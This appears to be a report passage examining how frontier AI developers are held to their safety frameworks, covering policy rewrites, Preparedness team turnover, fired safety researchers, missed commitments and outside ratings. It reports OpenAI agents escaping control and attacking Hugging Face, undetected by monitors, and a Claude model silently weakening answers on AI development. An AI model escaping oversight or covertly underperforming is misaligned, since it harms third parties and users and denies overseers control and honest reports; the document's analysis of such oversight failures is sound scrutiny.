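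The last of these changes came less than two months before Anthropic released Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic had published the next thresholds by then and tested Opus 4 against them, but its original promise also covered the tests.

Most of these reasons are plausible, and Anthropic tightened other rules in the same period. Version 2.0 introduced a threshold for AI research, internal criticism of risk assessments, and formal reports on capabilities and safeguards. Few outsiders would have noticed the relaxed rules without the changelog Anthropic published. But a board receives a proposal to relax a rule, and usually the reasons for it, from the people the rule constrains. It would help if relaxed rules applied only to models whose training had not yet begun, because Anthropic could then correct a bad rule without exempting a model it was about to release.

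### OpenAI's heads of Preparedness

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models. No head of the team appears to have held the post for a full year.

| Period | Head of Preparedness | Next role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor | Research on AI reasoning at OpenAI |
| Mid-2024 to spring 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Other work at OpenAI |
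| Spring 2025 to February 2026 | No publicly named permanent head | |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic | Research on the implications of self-improving AI |

While OpenAI had no head of Preparedness, it gave its first High rating for biology, to ChatGPT agent. Sam Altman advertised the post publicly in December 2025. OpenAI could still determine whether a model had crossed a threshold because the Safety Advisory Group advises and the chief executive decides.

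The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had broken up its team for assessing catastrophic model risks at the end of July, shortly after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams took over separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of an expected public share sale. It had earlier dissolved two other safety teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

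OpenAI denied disbanding the Preparedness team. It said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two sides therefore agree on much of the new arrangement and disagree mainly about whether the team still exists. Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, had left in July, so both posts changed hands or lapsed within weeks of OpenAI's first Critical determination.

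Under the new arrangement, a biologist who works beside the engineers may get a problem fixed sooner than a central team would, since colleagues can file warnings with a central team and then forget them. But as The Next Web points out, one team used to be responsible for the whole assessment. If a risk now falls between biology and AI research, each specialist can reasonably say it was someone else's responsibility.

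The turnover also makes it harder to question anyone about an old decision. If an assessment proves wrong two years later, the person who led it may have moved to another job and lost access to the records. OpenAI has had more continuity at the top. Altman has been chief executive throughout, except for a few days in November 2023.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three published a letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission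 Advisory Council.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI did not describe the information or say which rule each researcher had broken.

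Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR, which the company had itself brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter stated that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

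More details came from a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

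Disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. They can hide a leak, but people also use them for ordinary privacy, and once deleted they cannot clear the sender. The two accounts could also both be true, since OpenAI may have enforced a real confidentiality rule against people who thought their work required those conversations. To judge whether the punishment was fair, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff who did not work on safety.

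The lawmakers asked for some of this, including what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They gave the company until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

The case shows how narrow the legal protection is. California's SB 53 probably would not cover an employee's conversation with Redwood or METR, however good the employee's reasons.

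The dismissals could also discourage other staff, even if OpenAI was right about all three. Its safety researchers need to talk to outside evaluators to do their jobs, and they now know that a colleague says he lost his job over how he did this. A clear written rule on which conversations are permitted would reduce the uncertainty. The terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research in November partly do this, but by limiting whom Apollo may speak to freely.

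### Missed commitments

Outsiders can most easily spot a missed commitment when a company promised a specific document by a specific date. The table lists examples from the four developers with the best-documented lapses.

| Company | Lapse | Who drew attention to it | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Completed one round of tests three days late, and left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests | Anthropic, in October 2024 | It judged the added risk minimal and lengthened the interval between assessments |
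| OpenAI | Released its research agent, deep research, about three weeks before the system card in February 2025; released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one | Journalists and outside researchers | It published the first card late, and said GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a frontier model |
| Google | Made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before its first model card | Journalists, then 60 British politicians in an open letter | It published a short card and later a fuller report, and denied breaking its commitments |
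| xAI | Missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework; released Grok 4 in July without a safety report | The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies; researchers at rival companies | It published both documents in August 2025 |

None of these lapses is known to have caused a catastrophe or led to a fine. Publicity probably helped get some of the late documents published, but a report published after release cannot help anyone judge beforehand whether the release is wise. Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro, publishing a report on the model's frontier risks in November 2025, the same month it released the model.

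Google and OpenAI both defended themselves partly by how they classified their models. Google had called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Such distinctions can be legitimate, since an exhaustive report on every small update would waste effort. But the company chooses the label, and many people can use an "experimental" model as freely as any other.

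In February 2026, the Midas Project made the more serious accusation that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required, and had therefore broken SB 53. OpenAI had treated the model as having High cyber capability, which under the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the misalignment requirement to apply only when a model could also work autonomously over long periods. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

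This dispute was about whether OpenAI met the conditions for a release, which matters more than a late document. OpenAI's reading may reflect what its staff intended, but readers of the framework could not have known about the extra condition. OpenAI explained it only when it had a model that would otherwise have needed the safeguards.

A simple count of known lapses would be misleading because outsiders cannot detect some kinds. Anthropic ran a private test three days late, which is known only because Anthropic reported it. A rival that skipped an entire round of tests and said nothing would appear to have fewer lapses. Most known lapses are missing documents because outsiders can notice those, but poor tests and ignored objections could do more harm.

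California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack alleges failures of this less visible kind. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and that by OpenAI's own account it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The state says OpenAI then answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has ruled on these claims. If the claim about the subpoenas is true, even a state agency with legal powers struggled to get the explanation that accountability depends on.

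### Penalties for individual officers

Searches of news reports and official announcements up to early December 2026 found no case in which a board, regulator or court had penalised an officer over a threshold determination. Some officers may still have been penalised, because a board can cut a bonus or ease out an executive without announcing the reason, and the searches may have missed cases that are hard to find.

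The absence of known penalties is also weaker evidence than it looks, because there have been few decisions to punish. Suppose that executives had made ten bad threshold decisions, and that each independently had a 10 percent chance of leading to a public penalty. The chance of seeing no penalties at all would be

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

or 35 percent. The record therefore fits a system that punishes bad decisions occasionally as well as one that never does. It fits poorly with a system that punishes most of them, since at a 50 percent chance per decision the figure would be about 0.1 percent.

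In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of ignoring safety warnings and exposing children to danger, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The suit concerns harm to ordinary ChatGPT users, not a judgement about a catastrophic capability, but it shows that a state attorney general is willing to sue a chief executive personally over an AI product.

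Alabama's investigation is more relevant because it concerns oversight and safeguards in the Hugging Face attack. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) names Altman in its headline, but the subpoena it describes requires answers from the company. California's November suit names no officer. Altman may face pointed questions in all three cases but no personal penalty for approving a model.

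OpenAI's board imposed the most drastic sanction on record in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid." OpenAI issued its first Preparedness Framework a month later, so the dispute did not concern a threshold. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the events concluded that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal.

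Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, after more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive and used it, but they could not make the decision last against opposition from staff and investors. Later directors will know this when deciding whether to overrule a chief executive on a model release.

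### Outside ratings

Two nonprofits have graded companies on practices related to accountability. For its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute collects public information and companies' survey answers, and a panel of independent experts grades each company in six areas. One of these is governance and accountability, which includes topics such as legal structure, lobbying and whistleblowing. SaferAI scores companies' safety frameworks against risk management practices from other industries. Both published results in July 2025.

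| Company | Future of Life Institute: governance and accountability | SaferAI: overall risk management |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A− | 35% |
| OpenAI | C− | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | D | 20% |
| Meta | D− | 22% |
| xAI | C− | 18% |

Anthropic earned nearly the top grade from the institute and about a third of the available marks from SaferAI. These results are compatible because the two organisations assessed different things. The institute's panel credited Anthropic for its unusual legal structure, among other things, whereas SaferAI assessed how closely the company's written procedures matched those of a mature safety-critical industry. In the institute's next edition, published in December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both received C+ overall and Google DeepMind received C.

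After Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its policy, SaferAI lowered the company's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, largely because general aims had replaced specific commitments. This supports the critics' view that the new version made it harder to hold the company to its commitments, though SaferAI's method is bound to favour detailed commitments over flexible ones.

Both ratings depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company can score well for a policy that its staff do not follow. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the index to have published its full whistleblowing policy. It published the policy after reports about its restrictive exit agreements, which is evidence that exposure can change a company's rules. Yet fifteen months later, former employees were warning that their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak, which a rating of the policy could not have predicted.

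Neither method is fully neutral. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger AI regulation, although outside experts assign its grades. The panel is small, and its view of what deserves an A is partly subjective. SaferAI has to decide how much weight to give each practice. The 2025 grades also came before Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and before OpenAI reorganised its Preparedness work.

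### Whether a company can be held to rules it can rewrite

Critics argue that a company cannot be held to its own rules if the same executives write, interpret and amend them. When a model approaches a threshold, those executives can reinterpret the wording or, if it is too clear to reinterpret, change it.

Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before using it, and OpenAI added a condition to its cyber rule when GPT-5.3-Codex appeared to trigger it. Anthropic also revised its AI-research threshold while its own figures were approaching it. In each case the company gave a reason that an honest person could accept, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change was a sensible correction or merely a convenient one.

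The rules in safety frameworks do sometimes constrain companies. When Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its weapons threshold, it left the threshold unchanged and added filters and security controls, some of which slowed its systems or blocked legitimate requests. OpenAI likewise accepted a Critical rating for Astra that it could have disputed. Both companies followed their frameworks' rules on when to act, but they had more freedom to decide how much protection was enough.

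The documented lapses also suggest that precise promises hold companies to account better than vague ones. Nobody could argue about whether xAI had published its framework by 10 May, or whether Anthropic had tested a model within three months. OpenAI could argue about GPT-5.3-Codex because its rule was ambiguous. But this gives a company that fears embarrassment a reason to make its next promise less precise.

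Williams and Freund defend Anthropic's choice to drop its pause promise openly instead of leaving in place a commitment it would not follow. Their argument is a good one for promises that have become unrealistic, but it does not justify changing a promise just before it applies, when the company could have announced the change months earlier and let people object.

They also note that without the old language, it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments. Critics can therefore identify a breach of the current policy without being able to say what Anthropic has promised to do about it.

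### Whether publicity and staff have changed decisions

Defenders of the voluntary system argue that companies do face consequences, because they publish their rules and results, their employees read them, and a company that breaks its word loses trust. Each of these pressures has had some effect, but the evidence is uneven.

Publication had its clearest effect in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. A paragraph in the model's 319-page system card revealed that Fable would give weaker answers to requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that a backlash from researchers, developers and policy experts began within hours. By 10 June, Anthropic had told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible by showing users when it passed a request to an older model and giving developers reasons for refusals.

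Anthropic changed a decision within days because outsiders could see it in the company's own document. The case is less reassuring about thresholds, because the critics were mostly people who wanted to use the model and objected to receiving a deliberately weakened answer. Anthropic kept the restriction and changed only how it told users about it. Customers notice at once when a safeguard gets in their way but not when one is too weak, so their pressure will often push a company towards fewer restrictions.

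The backlash also gives companies a reason to disclose less. Anthropic faced it because it disclosed the safeguard, and a company that had left the paragraph out might have avoided criticism for months. Voluntary disclosure works only while companies think that being caught hiding something would hurt them more than admitting it.

The evidence on staff scrutiny is worse. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time, according to the lawmakers' letter, which cites the New York Times. Constantin adds that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress on 31 August.

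The employees appear to have been right about the weakness. On 29 October OpenAI reported that when it replayed the events of the attack, its new monitors raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. This somewhat overstates how well the monitors would have done, since OpenAI built them after it knew what had gone wrong. But it suggests that better monitoring could have prevented the attack or limited the damage. The staff had found the problem and told the right people, but their warning made no difference until another company had been attacked.

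Staff can have great influence when they act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used that influence to restore a chief executive whom the board had dismissed. Employees at AI companies often own shares, and many joined because they believe in the leadership, so they may not side with a director or safety researcher who wants to delay a model.

Reputation is the hardest of the three to assess, because companies rarely admit that they changed a decision to avoid embarrassment. Reputational pressure could explain why xAI published its documents, though late, and why Google published a later report more promptly, but both companies also faced new legal duties from the EU. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed real security failures, and its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra followed poor results in alignment tests. OpenAI might have taken these steps to protect its reputation, its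 systems or the public.

Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic when it dropped its promise to pause, but the company did not restore the promise in response.
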